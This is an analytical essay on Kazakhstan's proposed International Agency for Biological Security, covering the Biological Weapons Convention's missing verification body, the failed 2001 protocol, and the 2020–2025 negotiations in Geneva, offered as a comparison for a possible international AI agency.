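# Kazakhstan's Proposed International Agency for Biological Safety as a Comparison for an International AI Agency

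## Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no agency

In September 2020 Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety (IABS) that would be based on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and accountable to the UN Security Council. People who want an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI) might study the proposal because biology, like AI, is dual-use (it can serve peaceful or harmful ends), and because governments have tried for decades to create an agency for biology without success.

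### What the treaty bans and what it lacks

The BWC forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological and toxin weapons. It entered into force in March 1975 and was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons. It now binds 189 countries, known as its states parties.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs includes the full text in its introduction, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024). Article I bans any biological agent or toxin "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, along with weapons and equipment for delivering them. It doesn't list forbidden microbes, so the same culture of anthrax bacteria can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. To tell whether a state is complying, an outsider has to judge what that state intends to do with its microbes, and the treaty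 gives nobody the job of finding out.

The other main articles require states parties to destroy any stocks they hold, to help nobody else acquire such weapons and to adopt the national measures needed for the ban. Article X also requires them to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. The preprint *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that each state party interprets this duty for itself because no protocol (a supplementary agreement) or institution supports it.

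The BWC has meetings, a reporting scheme and a small office instead of an organisation. The Review Conference, which meets about every five years, makes the main decisions. The ninth, in 2022, set up a Working Group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty, and the tenth is due in 2027. Between Review Conferences, the states parties meet for three days each year to discuss money, membership and the work of the office.

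States parties agreed on the reporting scheme, known as confidence-building measures, in 1986. Each is supposed to report by 15 April every year on its high-security laboratories, biodefence research, disease outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons work and vaccine plants. The treaty's support office describes the scheme in a 2025 background paper titled with the treaty's full name. As of September 2025, the most reports submitted in a year was 113. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, only a little over half of the states parties report regularly. The support office collects the reports and passes them on, but no one is responsible for checking whether they are true.

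That office is the Implementation Support Unit, which the states parties created in 2006 and placed inside the UN's disarmament office in Geneva. It prepares the meetings, matches offers of help with requests for it and encourages more countries to join, but it cannot inspect anything. The 2022 Review Conference increased its staff from three to four, though the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five staff and an intern. The Convention's whole budget, including meetings, is just over $2.1 million a year, and almost two-thirds of the states parties pay less than $1,000 each.

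Even these sums arrive late. In March 2017 the Russian, British and US ambassadors wrote to their colleagues that the available money would cover the Unit's staff contracts only until the end of April, as Arms Control Law reported in *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017). A reserve fund set up in 2018 has eased the problem but not solved it, according to CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024), one of Richard Guthrie's daily reports from the Geneva meetings.

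A state that suspects another of cheating has one formal route to an investigation, which is to lodge a complaint with the UN Security Council under Article VI, with "all possible evidence" attached. The Council may then investigate, and every state party has promised to cooperate if it does. But the accuser must find the evidence without inspectors, and the Council has no duty to act. Any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto an investigation of itself or an ally.

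Russia was the first to try this route, in October 2022, when it claimed that the United States was supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, the other ten members abstained, and no investigation followed. A better-supported complaint against a permanent member would face the same veto.

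### What the nuclear and chemical agencies can do

International organisations check compliance with the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. Countries that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to it. Its inspectors then visit the sites, count and sample the material, and install cameras and seals. If they find a discrepancy, the matter goes to the agency's Board of Governors, a group of 35 states that can find a country in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. The Board decides by vote, and in February 2006 it reported Iran by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. The agency also helps its members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation, which gives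 countries with no interest in weapons a reason to belong.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the closer comparison, because chemistry, like biology, is mostly a civilian industry. It has roughly 500 staff. The budget decision of the OPCW (2025) set spending for 2026 at €82.9 million, more than forty times the BWC's budget. Of this, €33.2 million is for verification, which means checking whether states keep their obligations. The same decision approved 210 inspections of industrial sites for the year and described international cooperation and assistance as a core activity. The OPCW has money problems too, as 32 members were behind with their contributions.

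Any OPCW member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspect site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it. No state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, so it is hard to know how well the power would work. In 2021, however, members punished Syria by suspending its voting rights after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons.

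None of this proves that inspection would work for biology. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a plant needs particular chemicals to make nerve agent in quantity. But a few cells in a vial can grow into a stockpile in days, and the fermenters that grow them also make vaccines and animal feed. When states tried to give the BWC its own agency, they disagreed mainly over whether inspectors could tell weapons production from legitimate work.

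### The Soviet programme and the failed protocol

The case for inspection starts with the Soviet Union, which broke the treaty on a huge scale almost from the day it signed. It was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official papers. The *Kazakhstan Biological Chronology* (2009), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit group, dates the key step to 1973, when the Communist Party leadership and the Soviet government created Biopreparat. Its network of institutes officially did civilian research, which served as cover for military work. According to the chronology's 1972 entry, Moscow acted to stop its offensive work, but later entries contradict this.

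In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed an estimated 65 to 100 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for years. Other governments suspected a secret weapons programme but had no right to visit, and a complaint under Article VI would have gone to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. The programme continued after the Soviet Union dissolved, and in April 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered an end to all offensive biological weapons work.

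The BWC did achieve something. In *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), CBW Events argues that biological weapons never spread in the way many commentators feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. This is plausible but hard to test, since states may also have avoided the weapons because they are unreliable on a battlefield. The Soviet case shows only that a determined government could belong to the treaty and run an industrial weapons programme for almost twenty years without anyone being able to prove it.

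States parties had begun to look for a remedy before Yeltsin's order. In 1991 they asked a group of government experts which verification measures were scientifically and technically possible. In 1994 they set up an Ad Hoc Group to consider measures to strengthen the treaty, and from 1995 it negotiated a binding protocol over 24 sessions. In early 2001 governments still disagreed widely on many passages, so the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise draft. This draft, the closest the BWC has come to having an agency, would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, allowed visits to those sites and investigations of suspected breaches, and created an organisation to do this work.

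On 25 July 2001 the chief US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. He argued that it would not catch cheats. A state can hide biological weapons work in a small laboratory it never declares, so inspectors would spend their time at honest sites and might wrongly clear a state that was cheating. He also argued that visits would expose the secrets of US biodefence laboratories and drug companies, and that the protocol could weaken the export controls that supplier countries use to keep sensitive equipment from suspect buyers.

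Supporters of the draft, including European governments, answered that declarations and visits would make cheating harder and riskier, though they were never meant to guarantee detection. Investigations would give states a lawful way to follow up a suspicious outbreak. To protect secrets, the draft let the host country control what visitors saw, much as chemical companies already did with OPCW inspectors. Critics of the US decision added that negotiators had weakened the inspection provisions partly to meet US demands, so it was odd for the United States to reject the result as too weak.

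Both sides had a point, because the draft would have worked better against large programmes than small ones. A programme the size of Biopreparat, with thousands of workers and rows of large fermenters, would have been difficult to leave out of the declarations or to explain to visitors. The draft offered little protection against a team of ten people in a basement. The worry about trade secrets seems weaker, since the chemical industry has operated under inspections since 1997.

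The work ended because BWC bodies act by consensus, which means a proposal passes only if no state objects. Once the United States had said that it would accept no version of the protocol, the group could adopt nothing. CBW Events recalls in *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States Parties* (2025) that some delegations wanted to carry on anyway, and without the consensus rule they could have done so. The Review Conference opened that November. On its last day the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the chairman suspended the conference for a year.

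The treaty does not require unanimity for such a change. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect for the states that accept it once a majority of states parties have done so. The willing countries could have used that route and left the United States outside. But their inspection system would then have missed the country with the largest biotechnology industry, and other governments with doubts would have had an excuse to stay out too. The best argument for consensus is that an agency the major powers reject may be of little use.

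The rule does more harm when the dispute is trivial. At the annual meeting in December 2025, Russia objected to the arrangements for observers for the third year running. The chair paused the meeting for consultations, which were meant to last 20 minutes but took 90, and then announced that the meeting would deal only with procedure. It closed the same day. About a dozen delegations took the floor and none openly backed Russia, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). Many delegations submitted their planned speeches in writing.

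### Kazakhstan's own inheritance

Kazakhstan has never sought biological weapons of its own, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Kazakhstan Biological Overview* notes, but it inherited four sites where the Soviet Union had researched, produced or tested them. One was part of Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, the main Soviet open-air testing ground, where anthrax spores were still alive in the late 1990s.

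The most important plant stood at Stepnogorsk, a closed town in northern Kazakhstan. Soviet authorities set it up in 1982 to work out how to make biological agents in bulk. They did so after a leak at Sverdlovsk, which should have exposed the programme, led them to build a new factory. The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan's Stepnogorsk* quotes Ken Alibek, who ran the plant before he emigrated to the United States, as saying that a secret order told him to turn a "sleepy facility" into a munitions plant that would eventually replace Sverdlovsk.

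Russian funding stopped in 1991 and 1992, and Kazakhstan first tried to save the plant by converting it to civilian production. The government put in about $1 million. From 1994 the US Department of Defense and its partner firms added $5.8 million for a joint venture under the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which paid for the disposal of Soviet weapons. The venture soon collapsed because of bad management and poor infrastructure. In December 1996 the two governments signed a contract to dismantle the plant's military production equipment instead. The third phase of that work did not end until December 2000, and US contractors demolished two former production buildings in 2006, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*, a profile of the plant under its later name.

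Kazakhstan stayed outside the BWC through all of this. President Nursultan Nazarbayev signed the ratification law on 7 May 2007. Sources differ on the date of accession. AMPEID's *Kazakhstan*, a page in a database of health treaties and policies, gives 15 June 2007, while UN Geneva's *Early Results for Biological Weapons Convention Universalization Efforts* (2007) gives 28 June. The earlier date is probably when Kazakhstan deposited its papers in Moscow. The attempt to add a protocol to the treaty had failed six years before Kazakhstan joined, and the Implementation Support Unit was a few months old.

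## The proposal of 2020 and its first design, 2020–2022

Tokayev proposed the agency in an address to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2020, as one of five ideas for dealing with the COVID-19 pandemic. He also asked rich countries and UN agencies to help other states improve their health institutions. He wanted governments to take politics out of vaccines and agree to protect vaccine production and supply. He suggested revising the International Health Regulations, the global rules on reporting and handling outbreaks, to give the World Health Organization (WHO) more capacity. He also suggested a network of regional centres for disease control and biosafety, and offered to host one.

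Tokayev's last idea was a control system for biological weapons, which he thought the pandemic had made more urgent. He said in *The Future We Want, The UN We Need* (2020) that Kazakhstan would like to see a special multilateral body "based on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and accountable to the UN Security Council". He named the agency but did not specify its powers, members or budget before turning to debt relief and food reserves.

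The idea probably grew out of Kazakhstan's own response to the pandemic. In May 2020 the National Council for Public Trust, a Kazakh body that promotes political reform, called for a national biosafety system. The resulting law, which Tokayev signed two years later, covers natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate attacks. Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher, connects the agency with this law in *Biological weapons* (2025), published on his website, The Trench. He draws on a 2025 talk by Zauresh Zhumadilova, the head of a Kazakh centre for dangerous infections, who presented the agency as part of the country's response to biological threats from abroad. The dates are consistent with this link, but the talk came five years after the speech, and the law doesn't mention the agency.

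Translation added to the confusion about what the agency was for. In English, biosafety means preventing accidental infections and leaks, while biosecurity means preventing people from stealing or misusing microbes. Kazakh and Russian each have a single word for both. English speakers could reasonably expect an agency for "Biological Safety" to deal with laboratory accidents, which is close to the WHO's work, but Tokayev had introduced the agency as a way to control weapons. Kazakhstan replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the English name only in 2024.

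Zanders was one of the first to comment. In The Trench's *Biological weapons* (2020), he called the proposal worth exploring, but he couldn't tell what kind of body Kazakhstan had in mind. An agency accountable to the Security Council sounded like a unit inside the UN, while a multilateral body sounded more like the IAEA or the OPCW, which are governed by their member states. But those organisations report to both the General Assembly and the Council, and Tokayev had mentioned only the Council. Kazakhstan's diplomatic missions could not give further details.

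Zanders suggested two modest jobs for the agency, neither of which would require inspectors. It could collect news of unusual outbreaks as they happened, since the annual BWC reports cover only the previous year. It could also handle requests under Article VII, under which members promise to help a state endangered by a breach of the treaty. The treaty has no procedure for such requests. In exercises held between 2016 and 2019, participants hesitated to make one, because asking for help implies that another state has broken the treaty.

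### The concept note of 2021

Kazakhstan circulated a concept note in May 2021 and submitted a version to a meeting of BWC experts that August. The *Concept note on the creation of an International Agency for Biological Safety* (2021) again used the pandemic as its main argument, saying it had shown how badly prepared countries were and how destructive a biological weapon could be. The note also warned that climate change and damage to the environment would bring more new diseases, that terrorists might get hold of dangerous microbes, and that even peaceful research carried risks. Kazakhstan also pointed to accusations that the COVID-19 virus was made in a laboratory, and wanted a competent international body to counter disinformation of this kind.

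The note listed eight objectives and sixteen functions for the agency, which ranged from preventing weapons work to organising vaccine projects and making vaccines available to all countries. The agency would assess which biotechnologies were dual-use, build countries' capacity to detect biological threats and coordinate emergency help under Article VII. It would also compile and analyse the confidence-building reports, which would become mandatory, a change that alone would have altered the BWC considerably.

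For enforcement, Kazakhstan proposed "mandated powers to conduct inspection activities", with the IAEA as its example. It did not specify which sites inspectors could visit, who could send them or whether a government could refuse. Inspections would also have come later, because Kazakhstan wanted the agency's charter to concentrate on health and the exchange of scientific information and to leave guarantees of peaceful use to later steps. This order might have made the agency easier to accept, but it postponed inspections, which the BWC most lacks.

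The agency would also keep a UN register of biological discoveries with possible military uses. Kazakhstan didn't explain who would decide what belonged in it or who could read it. Making the register public would show anyone who wanted to make a weapon which discoveries to study, but keeping it secret would do little for transparency. The register would also be hard to keep up to date. Participants in a later conference on the proposal heard that the number of biotechnology publications had grown from 5,990 in 2001 to 29,893 in 2021.

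Export controls were another difficult subject. Kazakhstan wanted a multilateral system that was inclusive and fair but followed the basic principles of the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their controls on materials and equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons. Many developing countries regard the Group as a club of suppliers that withholds technology the BWC entitles them to. An inclusive system would need their consent, and they were unlikely to accept rules based on the Group's.

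A "small compact staff" would do all this work, some of them remotely from their own countries. Member states would pay according to the UN scale of assessment, which divides the UN's costs among its members mainly by national income. Kazakhstan left the size of the budget to be decided after states had agreed on the concept.

Kazakhstan was most candid about verification. Laboratories need dangerous microbes to study and treat the diseases they cause, so Kazakhstan accepted that possession alone does not prove a violation of the BWC. Compliance also depends on what a state intends to do with its microbes and equipment. Kazakhstan thought possession was enough to prove a violation in the case of chemical weapons, but this overstates the difference, because the chemical treaty also allows toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes.

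The admission fits badly with the choice of the IAEA as a model, because nuclear inspectors mainly account for material. A biological inspector who found anthrax in a freezer would have to work out why it was there. The inspector could, for example, compare the size of the fermenters with the laboratory's stated output, look for equipment that makes aerosols, read the records and interview staff. Kazakhstan described this problem, which had divided negotiators in 2001, but proposed no such methods and left the solution to later talks.

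### Overlap with the World Health Organization

The first official reactions were friendly but vague, and they committed no one to anything. On 8 September 2021 Kazakhstan presented the note to the BWC experts in Geneva, and most of the delegations that mentioned it welcomed it, according to CBW Events' *MX5 on institutional strengthening* (2021). Many added that details remained unresolved, including the agency's scope. Guthrie (2021) reported that speakers at the meeting of states parties that November called the proposal worthy of further consideration.

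More detailed criticism came on 12 April 2022, at a conference that Kazakhstan organised with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss training and research foundation. The Astana Times' *Experts Discuss Kazakhstan's Initiative to Create Global Agency to Address Biosecurity Issues* reported that all five permanent members of the Security Council were represented and that participants agreed on the need for a specialised international body. But Kazakhstan's own summary (2022) recorded criticism, without naming the speakers.

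Participants saw a conflict between the agency's ambitious tasks and its small staff. They pointed out that keeping the existing Implementation Support Unit at its current size would cost about $1.03 million and that the BWC was already short of money, while the IAEA's regular budget for 2020 was about €383.5 million. Some wanted a strong verification mandate, while others advised Kazakhstan to start with a few functions and set its plan clearly apart from the failed protocol of 2001. Another worry was that the treaty and the agency could end up with different members and obligations, because Kazakhstan had proposed an organisation open to "all interested states, primarily the BWC member states".

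One of the main objections was that the agency would duplicate the WHO's work, and participants cited vaccine projects as an example. Kazakhstan had tried to address this in the concept note by promising to cooperate closely with the WHO and coordinate with its reforms. Kazakhstan's *Updated concept paper on an International Agency for Biological Security (IABS)* (2024) returned to the issue, noting that the WHO already works on security as well as health. The WHO issues guidance on laboratory biosecurity and can send a biosafety and biosecurity inspection team.

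This is an odd defence, because it makes the overlap look larger. Kazakhstan presumably meant that the boundary is already blurred and that two organisations can work on both sides of it. A better answer would have been that the WHO has no mandate to judge whether a government is making weapons, and that if it tried, it would risk losing the cooperation it needs in an outbreak. The objection is therefore strong against the vaccine projects and the exchange of outbreak data, but weak against declarations and inspections. Kazakhstan could have answered most of the objection by dropping the health functions, though these were probably what attracted countries with little interest in weapons control.

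### Accountability to the Security Council

The other main objection was to making the agency accountable to the Security Council, as Tokayev's speech had worded it. Participants in the April conference thought some countries would find this hard to accept. They wanted the BWC's states parties to control the agency, and recommended an autonomous institution with its own budget and decision-making bodies. Zanders had raised the same problem in 2020, when he asked Kazakhstan to explain the wording. Several articles of the BWC already give the Council a role, and many see this as an obstacle to using those articles because nobody can predict what the Council will do.

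In its concept note, Kazakhstan wrote both that the agency would be accountable to the Security Council and that it would report periodically to the Council and the General Assembly. Kazakhstan didn't describe a governing board. How much the veto would matter depends on what "accountable" means. If the agency only had to send reports, as the IAEA and the OPCW do, the veto would hardly affect its daily work. If the Council could direct or stop the agency, each permanent member could use its veto to protect itself and its allies.

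There is a case for involving the Security Council. Kazakhstan argued that biological threats are threats to international security, for which the Council has main responsibility. The Council can also impose sanctions on any country, which a treaty body cannot, and its permanent members might be more willing to join an agency they could restrain. But an inspectorate can send its findings to the Council without taking orders from it, as the IAEA did with Iran.

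Kazakhstan largely conceded the point in its 2024 paper, acknowledging the concern and leaving any decision on the agency to the states parties. The agency would report every year to the General Assembly, and to the Council only when appropriate. It could also organise emergency help while the Council was deciding whether a state had been attacked. States would keep their right to complain to the Council under Article VI.

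### Russia's complaint as a test

Russia's 2022 complaint shows how much the choice of overseer would have mattered. In March, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia announced that it had found evidence of US-funded biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The UN's disarmament office repeatedly told the Council that it knew of no such programme. Russia replied, correctly, that the office relied on Ukraine's own declarations and could not check them. But Russia's evidence of weapons work was poor. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022), specialists in peaceful biological research saw nothing in the published material that was inconsistent with such research.

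Russia first called a consultative meeting of states parties under Article V of the treaty, held in September 2022. Russia objected to a US patent, the microbes in Ukrainian collections, US funding and a drone that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol. In *Biological weapon allegations*, Filippa Lentzos counted 42 states that rejected the claims. Another eight, including China and Iran, supported Russia's use of the procedure and thought questions remained, but only Russia alleged a violation. The meeting ended without a finding because it needed consensus and both the accuser and the accused were present.

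On 24 October Russia complained to the Security Council under Article VI and attached a draft resolution that would have set up a commission to report by 30 November. Its members would have been all 15 Council members, including Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. Zanders noted in The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) that states parties had never agreed how such an investigation should work. Russia was therefore in effect writing the rules for investigating its own complaint.

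The draft failed on 2 November because only Russia and China voted for it, and a resolution needs at least nine votes. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) explains that the three Western votes against it therefore did not count as vetoes. The shortage of votes is enough to explain the absence of a veto, though Zanders thought it meant that the Council had treated the matter as procedural.

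The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) records the different reasons the ten abstaining members gave. Ireland and Albania found no credible evidence. Norway didn't want to set a bad precedent and objected that the complainant had drafted the resolution. Mexico thought it unrealistic to investigate and report within 28 days. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on how Article VI should work before anyone used it. Brazil and India called for a binding agreement on verification.

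If the IABS had existed by then in the form Kazakhstan proposed in 2021, with Ukraine, Russia and the United States as members, it would have contributed mainly before the war. Ukraine would have filed mandatory declarations about its laboratories, and if inspections had already begun, the agency would have had its own records of what the laboratories held and did. The Council would then have had more evidence than Ukraine's reports and Russia's documents.

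Inspectors would have struggled after the invasion. A UN team cannot enter Ukrainian territory without Ukraine's permission, even where Russian troops control it. Those troops had already searched laboratories in the areas they occupied, so evidence from there would have been suspect. The dispute was also about purpose, and finding the microbes would not have shown whether Ukraine kept them for medicine or for weapons.

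It is also unclear who could have ordered an inspection. If the agency had needed the Council's approval, the same members would probably have voted the same way. With better evidence, Russia might have won nine votes, but the United States could then have vetoed the inspection, just as Russia could have vetoed an inspection of Russian laboratories. If the agency had been free to act alone, its findings could have helped undecided governments decide. Russia would probably have rejected a finding in Ukraine's favour, as it rejected OPCW findings on Syria. It would also have been awkward for an agency meant to fight disinformation to contradict one of the five governments with the most power over it.

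Putting the states parties in charge would not have solved this by itself, because the BWC's usual consensus rule had already prevented a finding in September 2022. Under majority voting, the states that took a position would easily have dismissed Russia's claims. For an agency of this kind, the voting rule matters as much as whether the Council or the states parties are in charge.

Kazakhstan asked the Review Conference, which opened on 28 November 2022, to create a working group specifically to set up the IABS, according to the UN disarmament office's page for the meeting, *Biological Weapons Convention Ninth Review Conference 2022* (UNODA, 2022). Kairat Umarov, Kazakhstan's first deputy foreign minister, appealed for support at a side event on 29 November, Delovoy Kazakhstan (2022) reported. The conference instead created the Working Group to strengthen the treaty as a whole, and Kazakhstan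 had to fit its agency into that much wider task.

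## The revised proposal and the negotiations in Geneva, 2023–2026

The 2022 Review Conference gave the BWC Working Group a broad mandate, which the group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes in full. Delegates were to develop measures, which could be legally binding, on seven topics: cooperation in peaceful biology, science and technology, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, emergency help under Article VII, and organisation and finance. They had fifteen days of talks a year from 2023 to 2026, and the Conference urged them to finish by the end of 2025 if they could. The Working Group works by consensus, and its report goes to the next Review Conference for a decision, so the group can only recommend creating an agency.

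The Conference had already decided to develop two mechanisms, one to help states cooperate under Article X and another to review scientific developments and advise the states parties. The Working Group only had to recommend how to set them up. The Conference had made no such decision about Kazakhstan's agency, and Kazakhstan had to argue for it under the last of the seven topics.

Kazakhstan submitted a new concept paper and a first outline of a statute in November 2023, and delegates discussed them on 8 December. According to BWPP's *WG discussions on organizational, institutional and financial arrangements* (2023), another of Guthrie's daily reports, many expressed broad support, though some only welcomed the chance to discuss what kind of institution the BWC needed. Delegates still disagreed about the Security Council's role, and some still worried about duplication. Several said that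 "form should follow function", meaning that states should agree on a body's tasks before designing it. This advice is sensible, but following it strictly could postpone an agency indefinitely, because states parties have disagreed about the main task, verification, since 2001.

### The General Assembly resolution

In October 2024 Kazakhstan took the idea to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, and proposed a resolution with Kiribati, Kyrgyzstan, Saudi Arabia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. During the negotiations other states preferred the word "security" to "safety", so Kazakhstan renamed its proposed agency accordingly. The resolution encouraged the Working Group to consider ways to create institutions for the BWC, and mentioned a possible "international agency for biological security" alongside other arrangements.

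The Committee adopted the resolution without a vote on 4 November, as the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2024) records. Hungary's much longer resolution on the BWC, adopted the same day, described the Working Group's mandate in detail but did not mention an agency. The full Assembly approved Kazakhstan's text on 2 December.

Several governments explained their reservations after the Committee's decision, and Zanders summarised them on The Trench. The European Union, speaking for its 27 members and five candidate countries, thought it premature to endorse one solution before the Working Group had finished. The United States wanted a self-governing organisation with a mandate distinct from those of the international health bodies. Switzerland objected that the decision belonged to the Working Group, not the First Committee. Singapore agreed and added that a technical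 agency would need to be free from outside interference when investigating possible violations.

Zanders's conclusion that all states had accepted the need for an international organisation goes too far. The resolution only asked the Working Group to consider a possibility, and it mentioned other arrangements in the same sentence. The General Assembly also decides by majority, so a government that disliked the idea could only have forced a vote, which it would probably have lost. In Geneva, where a single objection can block a decision, silence would be much stronger evidence of agreement. Kazakhstan nevertheless told the OPCW's members that the resolution's adoption "by consensus" was a sign of progress towards an agency. The resolution does show that no government thought the idea worth a public dispute, and it gave Kazakhstan an agreed phrase to use in Geneva.

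### The papers of November 2024

On 28 November 2024 Kazakhstan submitted the third version of its concept paper and a revised draft statute. The statute dropped much of the 2021 design, including the vaccine projects, the register of dangerous discoveries and the reference to the Australia Group. The agency would collect and share the confidence-building reports but no longer analyse them, using files, money and staff transferred from the Implementation Support Unit. States would decide later whether to make any of the reports binding.

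Kazakhstan also gave up on settling verification in advance. Under its *Possible elements of a Draft Statute of an International Agency* (2024), the agency would verify compliance under an annex to the BWC that states parties had yet to negotiate. Until they adopted it, the agency's staff would plan and prepare. Kazakhstan compared this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which assigned verification to an existing agency, the IAEA.

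The comparison supports founding an agency before states agree on everything it will do. But the IAEA's statute provided for inspections from the start, and the agency carried some out before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. The IABS would begin with no inspections and no agreed method for them. If the talks on the annex failed, the IABS would remain a larger version of the Implementation Support Unit.

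The draft statute has 24 articles and resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would create three organs:

- A Conference of Member States would meet every year, approve the budget and appoint the Director-General. Each member would have one vote.
- An Executive Council, elected by region for two-year terms, would supervise the staff and consider suspected violations. Kazakhstan left its size blank.
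- A Technical Secretariat would do the daily work under a Director-General, who could serve at most two four-year terms.

The Conference would settle procedural questions by simple majority and take decisions of substance "as far as possible by consensus". Kazakhstan did not specify what would happen if states could not reach consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses almost the same words but lets a two-thirds majority decide in that case. Without such a rule, the agency could face the deadlock that Kazakhstan wants it to end. The Executive Council would write its own voting rules, subject to the Conference's approval, so states could have the same dispute over voting there.

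A country that had served a term on the Council could not return for ten years, so China, Russia and the United States would each be absent most of the time. The IAEA and the OPCW reserve seats for countries with large nuclear or chemical industries. Kazakhstan's rule is fairer to small states, but countries with the most laboratories to inspect would have less reason to join.

The statute would take effect after 65 states had ratified it, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature. Kazakhstan took both conditions from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Sixty-five states is about a third of the BWC's membership, so the agency could exist even if most BWC members did not join. Amending the statute would be much harder, because every member of the agency would have to ratify the change. A single member could therefore delay the revision that Kazakhstan expected to make once states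 had agreed on verification.

Like Kazakhstan's concept paper, the statute retreats from the country's earlier position on the Security Council. The agency would help the UN Secretary-General use an existing power to investigate alleged uses of biological weapons. But the statute contains no penalties and no specific procedure for referring a violator to the Security Council. The agency's Executive Council could only inform members and take the matter to the Conference.

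Members would share the costs according to the UN scale, and any that fell two full years behind would normally lose their vote. Kazakhstan still gave no budget, but argued that a single organisation would be cheaper than several mechanisms. It suggested Geneva as the headquarters because the WHO and other partners are there.

### The American alternative and Russia's condition

The United States and ten other countries, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, put forward a different model at the same session. The United States' *Possible Structure/Functions of a BWC Implementation Organization* (2024) proposes the same three kinds of organ, but members would vote when they could not reach consensus. Staff would make "familiarization visits" to government laboratories that handle the most dangerous microbes and to the headquarters of declared biodefence programmes. Hosts would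 get plenty of notice and would not have to reveal military or commercial secrets.

These visits would be much weaker than inspections, and a state with something to hide could prepare for them. But the US delegation said they would not be voluntary, even though the US had rejected the 2001 protocol partly because of visits. The delegation estimated that the organisation would cost about half as much as the OPCW. That would be roughly €41 million a year, or about twenty times the BWC's present budget.

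Delegates discussed both models on 6 December 2024. Many thanked Kazakhstan for its flexibility and for changing the name. According to CBW Events, Russia then suggested it could support the IABS if the agency reported to the Security Council, and other delegations replied that any such body should answer to the BWC's states parties. The revised proposal had therefore removed an obstacle for most countries but created one for Russia. Kazakhstan needed both sides under the consensus rule, and no wording about "accountability" was likely to satisfy them both.

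### Two mechanisms before an agency

The Working Group meanwhile concentrated on the two mechanisms that the Review Conference had asked for. It did so partly because of that request, but the mechanisms were also easier to agree on because neither gives anyone the right to inspect a laboratory. Many developing countries wanted help under Article X, and most delegations wanted scientific advice. The two mechanisms are so closely linked politically that delegates have reordered paragraphs to make the two decisions mirror each other.

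The cooperation mechanism would have an advisory group open to all states parties, a smaller steering group and a fund of voluntary contributions. The science mechanism would bring together government representatives and independent experts, with temporary groups to study particular subjects. The draft report of October 2025 would have added three staff to the Implementation Support Unit, bringing it to seven, and ended the need to renew the Unit at every Review Conference.

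Kazakhstan had proposed that the IABS host both mechanisms, and the United States would also have moved them into its organisation. But each mechanism will start with its own rules, committees and funding, and a later agency would have to take these over and reconcile them. A larger and permanent support unit would also make the need for an agency less urgent. On the other hand, governments that have seen a small institution work may be more willing to pay for a bigger one, and the two mechanisms would give an agency work from its first day.

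After a seminar that Kazakhstan's foreign ministry held in Almaty on 14 October 2025, Zanders warned that the country's plan could drop out of the Geneva talks. He thought a statute with 24 finished articles left little room for negotiation while states were still deciding what an institution should do. He expected the piecemeal approach to last beyond the 2027 Review Conference and probably beyond the one after it.

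He suggested turning it into a testbed. Kazakhstan would invite scientists, academics and others to design parts of an organisation or to study a problem such as verification. It would then combine the best ideas into one or more models and circulate them as technical reports instead of formal proposals, so that governments could study them without taking a position. Canada did something similar during the chemical weapons negotiations, and in 1987 produced a study of how a verification organisation might work.

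Another technical study would be cheap, and it could supply the detail on biological inspections that Kazakhstan's papers have lacked since 2021. But it is unlikely to resolve the political dispute between Russia and its critics over who should control an agency.

### The draft report, from half agreed to nearly finished

The October 2025 draft recommended that states parties "continue to explore and develop options" for a dedicated organisation or other international agency, without choosing a model. It also proposed a new working group on compliance and verification, which would study what institutions verification required and report to the eleventh Review Conference, due in about 2032. Neither passage named the IABS. On that timetable, a decision to create an agency could be at least six years away, unless states called a special conference.

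Delegates missed their target of finishing in 2025. When the seventh session ended on 12 December, they had agreed on about half of the text, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). Iran had repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier discussions. The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, called an extra session for February 2026.

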